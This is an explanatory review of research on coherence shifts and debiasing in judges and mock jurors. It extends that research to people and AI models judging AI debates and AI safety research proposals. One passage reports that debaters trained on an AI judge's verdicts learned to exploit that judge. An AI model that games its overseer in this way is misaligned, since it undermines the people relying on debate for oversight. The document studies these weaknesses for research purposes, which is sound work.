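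Neither prior knowledge nor certainty about the decision was correlated with the bias, but a feeling of responsibility seemed to matter. When Schmittat and Englich made the non-specialists feel responsible for the case, the non-specialists' bias fell to the specialists' level. Schmittat and Englich conclude that specialists are less biased because of their motivation.

If this is right, a tax lawyer could match a criminal lawyer by taking a criminal case more seriously. It also counts somewhat against the idea that a network of beliefs settles in the same way however much a person wants to be accurate. But KPMG's auditors distorted information just as much when they knew they would have to account for their decisions. Perhaps people become more careful when they are responsible for the outcome but not when they only have to explain themselves, though the comparison is between different professions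 doing different tasks.

Experience did not help the police officers in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 293 current and future German officers the facts of a Dutch murder for which a court had convicted an innocent man. Participants first read about his confession and his history of approaching children, then learned that he could have had at most seven minutes to find the victims, commit the crime and flee. They still rated the likelihood of his guilt at 42 to 45 out of 100 on average.

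Officers who had worked for the criminal investigation office gave the suspect a rating about nine points higher than other officers did, and years of police work made no clear difference. Investigators may have learned to expect that a man who looks this suspicious is guilty, which would often be right. Or people who think that way may be more likely to become investigators. The officers averaged only three years of practical experience, so the study provides little evidence about veterans.

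Targeted training may do more than general experience. *A Cognitive View of Policing* reports a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. The training taught officers to consider different interpretations of a situation. Afterwards, trained officers considered a wider range of evidence and thought of more explanations for people's behaviour. However, a person can list several explanations and still shift towards one of them, so the trial doesn't prove that the training would reduce coherence shifts.

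### What the vignettes leave out

A judge in one of these experiments reads a short file alone and ticks a box, whereas a judge in court usually has to give reasons, may sit with colleagues, and knows that a higher court could reverse the decision. Engel describes this as a trade-off, since simplifying a case lets researchers isolate a cause, but the result may not hold in a court with so many safeguards.

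A judge who tries to explain in writing why an alibi is false may discover that there is no good explanation. But a judge who has already decided may write reasons to fit the verdict, and Engel cites an experiment in which judges' reasons could disguise a biased decision.

Judges who decide together are harder to study, because courts keep their deliberations secret. In an experiment by van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw that Engel describes, panels made fewer errors than individuals. Adding up the members' votes was enough to reduce errors, and discussion introduced no new bias. The benefit of voting depends on members making different mistakes. If each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 70% of the time.

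Coherence shifts could fall anywhere between these extremes. In a case as evenly balanced as the libel suit, judges might shift in opposite directions, and their errors would partly cancel out. A striking piece of evidence that comes early might push all three the same way.

The possibility of an appeal also seems to help. Feess and Sarel found in a 2018 laboratory experiment that it made decisions more accurate, which Engel attributes to people's wish to avoid mistakes and protect their reputation. That wish should encourage a judge to work harder. The possibility of an appeal less clearly helps a judge who already feels certain, since someone who sees no weakness in a decision has little reason to fear a reversal.

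Time is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. When Israeli judges' caseloads fell, they put more work into each case, and claimants in civil suits won more often. In another experiment that Engel cites, law students under time pressure were more likely to apply the law straightforwardly but felt less confident. A half-hour vignette can't reproduce the pressure of a full docket or the weeks that a long trial allows for second thoughts.

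Engel and Glöckner cite a 2008 study by Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues in which coherence shifts disappeared after some time, so the weeks between hearings could matter. A judge who adjourns a case for a month might return with a more balanced view of the witnesses, or might read the notes from the last hearing and form the same view again.

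## Attempts to reduce the shift

An adjournment can help only after a judge has formed a view of the case. Researchers have also tried to intervene earlier, while people are forming a leaning, rating the evidence or committing to a verdict. The table lists the main attempts by the step they act on.

| Step | Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a leaning | Read the defence's account straight after the prosecution's | No clear reduction | A change in the order of a trial |
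| Rating the evidence | List the flaws in every item | No reduction | Writing about every item |
| Rating the evidence | Write reasons for and against holding a fact against a witness | Slight effect at most | A few sentences of writing |
| Rating the evidence | Estimate probabilities item by item and let a computer combine them | People who convict and people who acquit end up closer together | A model of the case and many estimates |
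| Committing to a verdict | Consider that the other side is right | Shift about halved | One instruction |
| Committing to a verdict | Expect to justify the decision, or to earn money for accuracy | Little or no reduction in most experiments | Small payments or none |
| Checking afterwards | Wait, then give the ratings again | Shift often fades | Minutes to a week |

Most of these experiments can't show whether people became more accurate, because the cases had no known right answer. Ratings that move closer to neutral are more accurate only if they were too extreme before. For example, a juror who is rightly almost certain of guilt would become less accurate if they gave the alibi more credit.

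### Keeping a leaning from forming

Courts already tell jurors to keep an open mind until the end, but students who watched a Wisconsin court's video with that message still distorted the testimony. Postponing the verdict doesn't prevent the shift either. The students who waited for Judge Brown still shifted, because most of the shift comes before anyone commits to a verdict. In a network model, the evidence and the possible verdicts start to influence one another as soon as a person understands what the case is about, and an instruction to wait doesn't remove those links.

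Carbone tried to reduce the shift by giving people a rival story before they saw the evidence. In an online experiment, 276 students read a summary of the case against David Mitchell, followed by the prosecution's account, which portrayed him as a hot-headed colleague of the victim with a grievance over an important project. About half then read the defence's account, which attributed the death to a random killing in the park, before seeing six items of evidence. The others read and rated the evidence before reading the defence's account. Everyone gave a verdict and rated the evidence at the end.

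The timing made no significant difference to confidence or verdicts. When the defence answered at once, 38% convicted, and when it answered late, 36% did. The final ratings of those who convicted were almost identical in the two groups. Those who acquitted gave an average rating of −1.66 when the defence answered at once and −1.19 when it answered late (p = .09).

Carbone takes that last difference as a tentative sign that a prompt answer from the defence reduces coherence effects. But −1.66 is further from neutral than −1.19, in the direction of the verdict these people gave, so their reading of the evidence was if anything more one-sided. Another result does support Carbone's interpretation, though it was not significant either: the ratings of those who acquitted were slightly less consistent with one another when the defence answered at once (an alpha of .59 against .70). Nobody rated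 the evidence before reading about the case, so the experiment couldn't measure the shift directly. The late group had also already recorded one set of ratings, which may have kept their final ratings closer to neutral.

The defence's account still seems to have had an effect when it came late. People in that group who went on to acquit moved from an average of −0.04 to −1.19 after reading it, while those who convicted hardly moved. Sorting people by verdict exaggerates this contrast, since the people who acquitted were probably the ones the account had persuaded. Even so, reading the prosecution's account first did not stop the group from responding to the defence's.

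### Considering the opposite

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to think of reasons one's current view may be wrong, or of how the evidence would look if it favoured the other side. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether it reduced bias in how people read new evidence on social issues and in how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted people either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

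Considering the opposite corrected these biases better than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The improvement probably wasn't just obedience, because an appeal to fairness makes it even more obvious what the experimenter wants. The result suggests that people can sincerely try to be fair and still fail because the other possibility doesn't occur to them. A similar exercise reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure had less influence on experts who had listed arguments against it.

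Simon tried to reduce coherence shifts by asking participants, towards the end of a study but before their final decision, to consider that the other side of the case was right. According to Carbone, this reduced the shift by about half, although the shifts weren't always large to begin with, which made any reduction harder to see.

Halving a shift could change a verdict. In the invented case, a leaning towards guilt raised a juror's probability of guilt from the 75% the evidence justified to 94%. Halving that increase in log-odds would leave the juror at about 87%, below the 91% threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

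Carbone hoped to do better by starting earlier and repeating the exercise. The 306 mock jurors who judged Mitchell in the first experiment were randomly divided into four groups. Before the case, two groups received "devil's advocate" instructions to look at each item as the opposing lawyer would. After reading each item, they wrote down any flaws or alternative explanations they could find, and anything that might help that lawyer's side.

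These are the average final ratings, where positive numbers point to guilt:

| Verdict | With devil's advocate instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| Not guilty | −1.71 | −1.17 |

Neither difference was significant, but whether they convicted or acquitted, the jurors who had looked for flaws gave the more extreme ratings. A small experiment can miss a real benefit, but the 95% confidence intervals implied by Carbone's test statistics allow for a reduction of at most about 0.3 points among those who convicted and 0.1 among those who acquitted. The average shifts were about 1.4 and 0.7 points. If the jurors who looked for flaws started out like the others, the exercise almost certainly did not halve the shift.

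The instructions also had no significant effect on verdicts or confidence. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the jurors raised 7.4 objections on average, and those who raised more gave final ratings just as extreme as those who raised fewer.

The wording may explain why Simon's instruction worked and Carbone's didn't. Simon's participants had to imagine that the other side was right about the whole case, while Carbone's had to find fault with every item, including the ones that contradicted their leaning. A juror who leans towards guilt and looks for flaws in exonerating fingerprints will probably find some, and then has a reason to discount the fingerprints. Discounting the other side's evidence accounted for almost all of the shift in Engel and Glöckner's experiments, so Carbone's exercise may have contributed to the shift.

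Timing may be another reason, since a juror has no conclusion to doubt at the start of a case. But an instruction given shortly before the final ratings may act as a hint that leads people to moderate their answers for a few minutes without seeing the case differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving each instruction early to some people and late to others.

Carbone's instructions may have made verdicts depend less on the order of the evidence, even though the ratings stayed as one-sided as before. Among jurors who received no instructions of this kind, 52% convicted when the prosecution's evidence came last and 27% when the defence's did. The order had no significant effect in any of the three groups told to play devil's advocate, to prepare to justify their decision, or to do both. This would be an improvement, because the order of the same evidence shouldn't decide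 a verdict. But Carbone analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one of four groups is weak evidence that the groups differed.

Another technique is to consider several possible explanations without arguing against any of them. Carbone describes a 1995 experiment by Hirt and Markman in which people read about two sports teams and then explained how a particular result might happen, such as a landslide for one team. Explaining a team's victory made people more likely to predict that the team would win. This bias disappeared if they also explained a second result, even when that result was a narrow win for the same team. Apparently, people could avoid the bias by noticing that other results were possible, without having to argue for the other team.

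Carbone's experiment on the timing of the defence's account was based on this idea but showed no clear benefit. Carbone's participants read the rival account, while Hirt and Markman's made up their own, and people tend to find their own counterarguments more convincing. The bias in the sports experiment may also have been easier to remove because the experimenters had created it by assigning a result to explain, whereas a juror's leaning usually has some evidence behind it.

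### Writing down reasons and probabilities

Judges often have to give written reasons, and some report that a decision that had seemed sound "won't write". In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested a small version of this requirement on 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges at Swedish municipal courts. The judges read about a witness to an assault outside a cinema who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and said how far his conviction counted against his credibility. Before answering, some had to write down why it would and would not affect his credibility.

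Writing reasons made little difference. Among the professional judges, 21% of those who wrote reasons held the conviction against the witness to some degree, compared with 24% of the others. None of the seven professional judges who said it counted clearly or strongly against him had written reasons. Among the lay judges, the shares were 38% with reasons and 37% without. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, but only a 38% probability that it did so for lay judges.

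Even the slight effect on professional judges may partly result from who was counted. Zenker and colleagues excluded judges who were supposed to write reasons but didn't, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Zenker and colleagues also treated any reduction in the weight of the conviction as a reduction in bias, but they had no correct answer to compare the judges with, and a history of arms trafficking might be a fair reason to trust someone a little less. The judges gave no verdict, so the experiment concerns the weight of a single fact and not a coherence shift.

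In a more ambitious method, people judge each item of evidence but do not combine the items themselves. In an experiment with a case about money taken from a safe, participants estimated how probable guilt was at the outset. They also estimated how probable each item of evidence and each intermediate claim would be if the claims it depended on were true and if they were false. A computer then combined each person's estimates in a probabilistic network of the kind Pearl developed.

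For people who convicted, this calculation gave a lower probability of guilt than their overall impression did, and for people who acquitted it gave a higher one. The two groups' calculated probabilities were therefore closer together than their overall impressions, even though they had read the same evidence very differently. If the calculations are right, some people convicted on evidence that, by their own estimates, did not meet the standard of proof.

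This comes close to testing whether people count evidence twice. The network can't double count, but it also can't correct the estimates people give it. Someone who already leans towards guilt may give estimates that favour guilt.

Random error could also explain the convergence. People find conditional probabilities hard to estimate, so their answers probably contain a lot of it. If researchers group people by verdict and then replace their stated beliefs with an error-prone calculation, the groups will look more alike even if the calculation is no closer to the truth. Researchers could settle this by using cases with known answers.

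The method is also hard to apply in practice. Someone has to decide which claims depend on which before anyone can estimate probabilities, and that person's view of the case will influence the result. A court could more easily use the method as a check, by asking a judge who feels sure of guilt to explain the difference when the calculated probability is much lower.

### Payment and accountability

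Paying people hasn't stopped them from distorting evidence, which suggests that carelessness isn't the cause. DeKay reports that distortion persisted when Meloy, Russo and Miller (2006) paid people for accuracy, as it did among the former advocates whom Engel and Glöckner paid. A plausible explanation, from Larrick's *Debiasing* (2004), is that incentives and accountability have limited success unless people already have the skills to do better. For example, a juror who doesn't notice that the alibi has started to sound worse can't correct for it, even with a reward for accuracy.

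Accountability has had mixed effects, as the results for salespeople and auditors showed. Carbone told half of the mock jurors in the first experiment that they would have to justify their decision to the lawyers in writing and to the researcher in person, and reminded them twice. Carbone expected this to increase the shift, because people who want to seem competent might prefer a clear-cut view of the case. It had no significant effect in either direction.

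In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability makes people more self-critical only when they expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

The audience's views matter because people who know them can adjust to them. Carbone describes a 1999 experiment by Pennington and Schlenker in which participants decided how to punish a student for cheating. They recommended a milder penalty when they expected to meet the student afterwards than when they expected to meet the student's professor.

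Carbone's instructions met only some of Tetlock's conditions. The jurors knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. But the instructions suggested that they imagine convincing someone who saw the case differently, which encourages preparing a persuasive argument rather than questioning one's own view. The jurors also stated a leaning halfway through, so by the end they had an earlier opinion to defend. A fairer test would have jurors explain the strongest points on both sides to someone whose opinion they couldn't guess. Schmittat and Englich made lawyers less biased by making them feel responsible, which is a reason to try this.

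### Waiting for the shift to fade

Ratings shift even when people wait before reaching a verdict, but they may shift back afterwards. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied this in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* with students who imagined choosing a first job in marketing. A store chain called Bonnie's Best offered a salary $800 above the industry average and a good holiday allowance, but also a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. Its rival, Splendor, offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below average.

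The students rated the desirability of each feature before they saw the offers, immediately after choosing, and again later. In the first experiment, 28 students gave their last ratings after a week. In the second, 82 students faced the same choice and then another, between Grand Value and Zacks, and gave their last ratings ten minutes after finishing. The table shows how far the average rating favoured the job the student chose, on a scale from −5 to 5.

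| Choice | Before | Just after choosing | Later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor (28 students) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 | One week |
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor (82 students) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | About 15 minutes |
| Grand Value or Zacks (82 students) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 10 minutes |

The shift had gone after a week. Simon and colleagues also grouped students in the second experiment by the job they chose, and report that the shift faded within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, which made up 63% of the students. As a result, the shift in the first of the two choices had hardly faded on average, even though more time had passed since that choice than since the other. It is therefore safer to conclude that the shift fades within a week than within minutes.

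The students also rated how much weight each consideration deserved, from 0 to 8. In the first experiment, the weight they gave to considerations against their choice fell from 5.7 to 4.6, and a week later it had recovered only to 4.8. People may go back to disliking a long commute as much as before while still thinking commutes matter less.

A constraint network can explain why a shift would fade, because choosing changes the temporary activation of the nodes but not the more durable links between them. Changes in the questions may also have contributed. Students rated a cubicle in general before choosing and again later, but just after choosing they rated the cubicle "at Bonnie's Best", which also offered a better salary. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could explain why all the features shifted in the predicted direction.

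*Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* contrasts these results with a 2012 report by Sharot and colleagues, who found preferences that lasted for years after people formed them. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as a driver might who regrets buying a car and remembers it whenever they buy petrol. The students in their experiments had reason to forget the choice, because they read in the last questionnaire that the offers were no longer available.

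Unlike the students, a judge who adjourns a trial still has an open case and the notes from it. The students also never had to choose between the same jobs again, so the experiments don't show whether the shift would have come back if they had. Researchers could find out by having mock judges decide a case, wait a week, rate the evidence item by item without seeing their earlier answers, and then decide again. If the ratings returned to neutral during the week but shifted the same way at the second decision, an adjournment alone would help little, and the judge would do better to base the decision on the ratings from the end of the break.

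## People and AI models judging long AI-written arguments

People who supervise AI systems often have to judge long arguments about unfamiliar subjects without the time or knowledge to check every step. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the model for producing the kind people prefer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these preferences can depend on an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the reader's views.

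One proposed remedy is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018. AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or AI judge picks one. Typically, two copies of the same model each receive an answer to defend and write a few rounds of arguments and replies, and the judge reads the transcript before deciding. In training, the winner gets a reward. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that debaters do best by arguing for the truth.

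*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares AI debate to a trial, in which opposing sides try to persuade a fact-finder who wasn't at the scene. The judge has to reach a single verdict from conflicting claims, many of them open to interpretation, and mock jurors' ratings shift under much the same conditions. But AI debates have no witnesses, so the advocates supply everything the judge reads. Developers can also train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which might teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

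Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps judges at all. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this work in 2024, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Neither experiment compared judges with different prior beliefs.

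### Judges with different prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether surgical masks block more than homemade cloth ones. They gave a verdict and their confidence in it before and after following a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o. In other sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both formats.

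In 2026, Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They first asked participants about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and gave up. Afterwards, 92 people read a debate about the statements and chose again, while 80 others questioned a single adviser.

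The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after. The first two rows come from Rahman and colleagues and the last two from Carro and colleagues.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Correct general belief about the technology | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Wrong general belief about the technology | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |

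Debate improved accuracy in every group. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the overall gain from 41% to 58% was statistically significant, but neither group's gain was significant on its own. Part of the gain in the last row could come from people becoming unsure and guessing, since random guessing would raise their accuracy from 20% towards 50%.

Guessing doesn't explain the whole result, though. About 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one after the debate, while about 11% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it. With a single adviser, the figures were 41% and 44%. People changed their minds more often with the adviser, but they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

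A wrong general belief didn't seem to make people harder to correct. Among those who started with the wrong specific answer, the debate corrected 13 of the 36 whose general belief was wrong and 6 of the 18 whose general belief was right, about a third of each group. But the groups were small, and people had little reason to feel strongly about nuclear fusion.

Confidence in the first answer may matter more. After a debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people corrected 62% of their low-confidence wrong answers but only 33% of their high-confidence ones. This gap could arise because a leaning makes people read opposing arguments less favourably, but it would also arise if they read them fairly. Suppose the evidence in a debate favours the right answer with a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who was 60% sure of the wrong answer should fall to 27% and switch, while someone who was 90% sure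 should fall only to 69% and keep the same verdict.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people switched answers in about 60% of sessions where the adviser argued against their first answer. About half switched even when their first answer was right and the adviser was wrong. These counts suggest that people were easily persuaded, which is a different problem from clinging to an early leaning. Rahman and colleagues instead suggest that people often resisted an adviser who disagreed with them.

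In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, the average of the squared penalty that de Finetti studied. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. With their confidence ratings treated as probabilities, people scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after talking to an adviser, which is considerably worse.

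In one experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate changes people's views on claims it didn't cover. After reading a debate about one statement, 89 people judged another statement about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58%, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 51% on the first statement before the debate. Even a clear effect would not have demonstrated a coherence shift, because the researchers had told the debaters to argue from the general belief, and someone who learns that supersonic airliners existed has good reason to change their mind about related claims.

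### Speaking first in front of a human judge

Liu and colleagues gave 369 people AI-written debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The mock jurors who judged Hans H. gave more weight to the evidence they heard last, so this looks like the opposite effect. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. Four stories are far too few for differences in difficulty to cancel out, although Liu and colleagues write that their design balanced speaking order and so avoided confounding. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers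 analysed, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% were right in the other two, but those two may have been harder.

Six AI models also judged the four unaltered debates. They chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 judgments (38%), whereas people did so 71% of the time. This makes it a little less likely that the first speakers simply had the better case, because the models should then have tended to favour them too. But the models may have had an order bias of their own. Researchers could settle the question by running each debate in both orders.

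The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and needless length, which moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards the side that used them.

In these debates, the 107 people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. By contrast, when Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The choice of cases may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used the innocent person whom readers of the original story had most often accused as the rival suspect, so every case had a convincing wrong answer.

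### AI judges, order and assigned beliefs

Order effects are easier to test in AI judges than in people, because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of seeing the same material in a different order.

In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had four AI models debate 145 moral and political questions with no agreed answer, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whichever spoke second. Order alone may not explain this, because the second debater could read and attack the first one's latest argument and had the last word. In another version, both debaters wrote at the same time, which lets researchers swap the order of the arguments without changing a word. Carro and colleagues did this swap in both years to cancel out any effect of position.

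The 2026 experiments also tested prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues told some copies of each AI judge to hold the correct general belief about a technology and others to hold the wrong one, then had both groups judge the same debates. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 91% to 93% in copies with the correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% in those with the wrong belief. In panels of three, before the judges had talked to one another, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% with the correct belief and fell from 11% to 4% with the wrong one.

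The two groups moved apart after reading the same arguments, much like the supporters and opponents of the death penalty in Lord and colleagues' experiment. But the models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it only for sufficiently strong reasons, so they may have been playing a part more fully as they got more material. The pattern also varied between models. When the models were given the wrong belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

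Without an assigned belief, most of the AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. These results provide little evidence of how a judge would handle questions it could not already answer. The researchers also deliberately chose judges weaker than the debaters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

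Asking a model to imitate a particular person doesn't make it a good substitute for that person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. After debates, its judgments matched the corresponding person's 66% of the time, compared with 68% without those details. The imitations were also more accurate than the people, at up to 78.5% compared with 70%. Researchers who want to know how a person's beliefs affect their reading of a debate therefore still need to test people.

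### Early answers and later reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces this text piece by piece, with everything written so far as part of the input for the next piece. If it names a likely answer in the first few lines, it does the rest of its reasoning with that answer in its input. This resembles a juror who already leans toward a verdict, but it doesn't show that the early answer distorts the later reasoning, since a good early answer should influence what follows.

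*When Order Matters* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from debates among models. One strong model and two weaker ones spoke in turn, then chose an answer by majority vote. When the strong model spoke first, it had more influence and the group was more accurate than when it spoke last. It makes sense for weaker models to follow a stronger one, but the speaking order should not affect how much they do.

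The influence of speaking first may also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three AI agents, a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral one, debate in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' attitudes in the opening rounds leaned towards the party that had spoken first. By the closing remarks, their attitudes no longer depended on whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate.

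In both experiments, the early answer came from another speaker, so neither shows how a model responds to its own early answer. The answer format can also make a model commit early. Liu and colleagues had their AI judges give a verdict first, then their confidence, then a reason of at most 25 words. Unless a model had reasoned privately beforehand, its stated reason could only justify a choice it had already made. Engel and Rahal raised a similar doubt about the ratings people give after a verdict.

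### Judging AI safety research proposals

Unlike a detective story, much of the work that people may want AI systems to do, including AI safety research, has no known answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and models judge such work. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

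Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. This 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and it measures agreement rather than correctness.

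The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and most others did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

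The recorded discussions show several ordinary reasons why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Coming to like a proposal might also make someone find its method more convincing, but *TASTE* didn't test for this, and the disagreements can be explained without it.

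### A test that would measure the shift

The next table grades the parallels with research on mock jurors and other decision-makers. "Measured" means an experiment tested the effect itself, "suggested" means the results fit but have another good explanation, and "only analogous" means only the situations are alike.

| Effect | Evidence from judges of AI-written text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People with different prior beliefs reach different verdicts | Those with a wrong general belief were less often right, before and after debates | Measured |
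| Confidence rises without better accuracy | People became surer after hearing a single adviser | Measured |
| Order changes AI models' judgments | Swapping two proposals changed models' preferences | Measured |
| Order changes people's verdicts | The first speaker won more often, but in different stories | Suggested |
| A leaning changes how people read later arguments | Confident people corrected their mistakes less often | Suggested |
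| A model's early answer distorts its later reasoning | Models responded to earlier speakers | Only analogous |
| Experts reinterpret details to fit an overall preference | Researchers disagreed about the same proposals | Only analogous |

None of these experiments measured a coherence shift. They recorded verdicts, confidence or overall scores, but no judge, human or AI, rated the separate claims in a debate before reading it and again after deciding. Researchers could collect those ratings with the libel-case method, and could improve on it by choosing questions whose answers they know.

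Researchers would first pick claims from each side of a debate and establish which of them are true. Judges would rate the probability that each claim is true in isolation, without knowing what the debate is about. They would then read the debate, give a verdict, and rate the same claims in exactly the same words. If there are *n* claims, the size of the shift is

shift = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ)

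where sᵢ is +1 if claim *i* supports the judge's verdict and −1 if it opposes it. To see whether the shift made the judge more accurate, researchers would also compare the average squared error before and after:

error = (1/n) Σ (ratingᵢ − truthᵢ)²

where truthᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

Suppose each side makes one true claim and one false claim, and a judge first gives all four a probability of .6. The judge then decides for side A, raising both of A's claims to .8 and lowering both of B's to .4. The shift is .2, and the average squared error rises from .26 to .30. The judge's view of the claims is now less accurate, even if A's answer is correct. If such shifts reduced the error over many debates, they would look more like learning.

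A good rebuttal is a legitimate reason to doubt a claim, so this comparison alone wouldn't separate coherence shifts from ordinary persuasion. Researchers could add a piece of strong evidence, like the DNA in the theft case, to randomly chosen copies of a debate. The evidence should bear on the verdict but be logically irrelevant to some of the other claims. If ratings of those claims also changed, the likely cause would be the judge's leaning. Half the judges should read the debate in reverse order. Another group should rate the claims twice without reading a debate, to show how much ratings change on their own.

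AI judges would allow some tests that are impossible with people. One copy of a model could rate the claims in isolation and another could rate them after the debate, so the second couldn't repeat the first copy's ratings from memory. Researchers could also directly test the effect of an early answer by putting a randomly chosen verdict at the start of a model's reasoning and checking whether its ratings of the claims moved to match. Models might also help prepare the materials. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, had AI models rate how well pairs of statements fit together, then used an algorithm to find the most coherent set. Researchers could use such ratings to set the links in a constraint network before any judge had seen the debate, and so predict which claims should shift.

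The debates should also be longer. Those in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments had at most about 600 words, and Liu and colleagues' had roughly 600 to 800. A 10,000-word argument might produce larger shifts because readers would remember an overall impression better than the separate claims. Or it might produce smaller shifts because it would contain more evidence that is hard to explain away. Researchers could test this by putting the same claims in a short debate and a long one.
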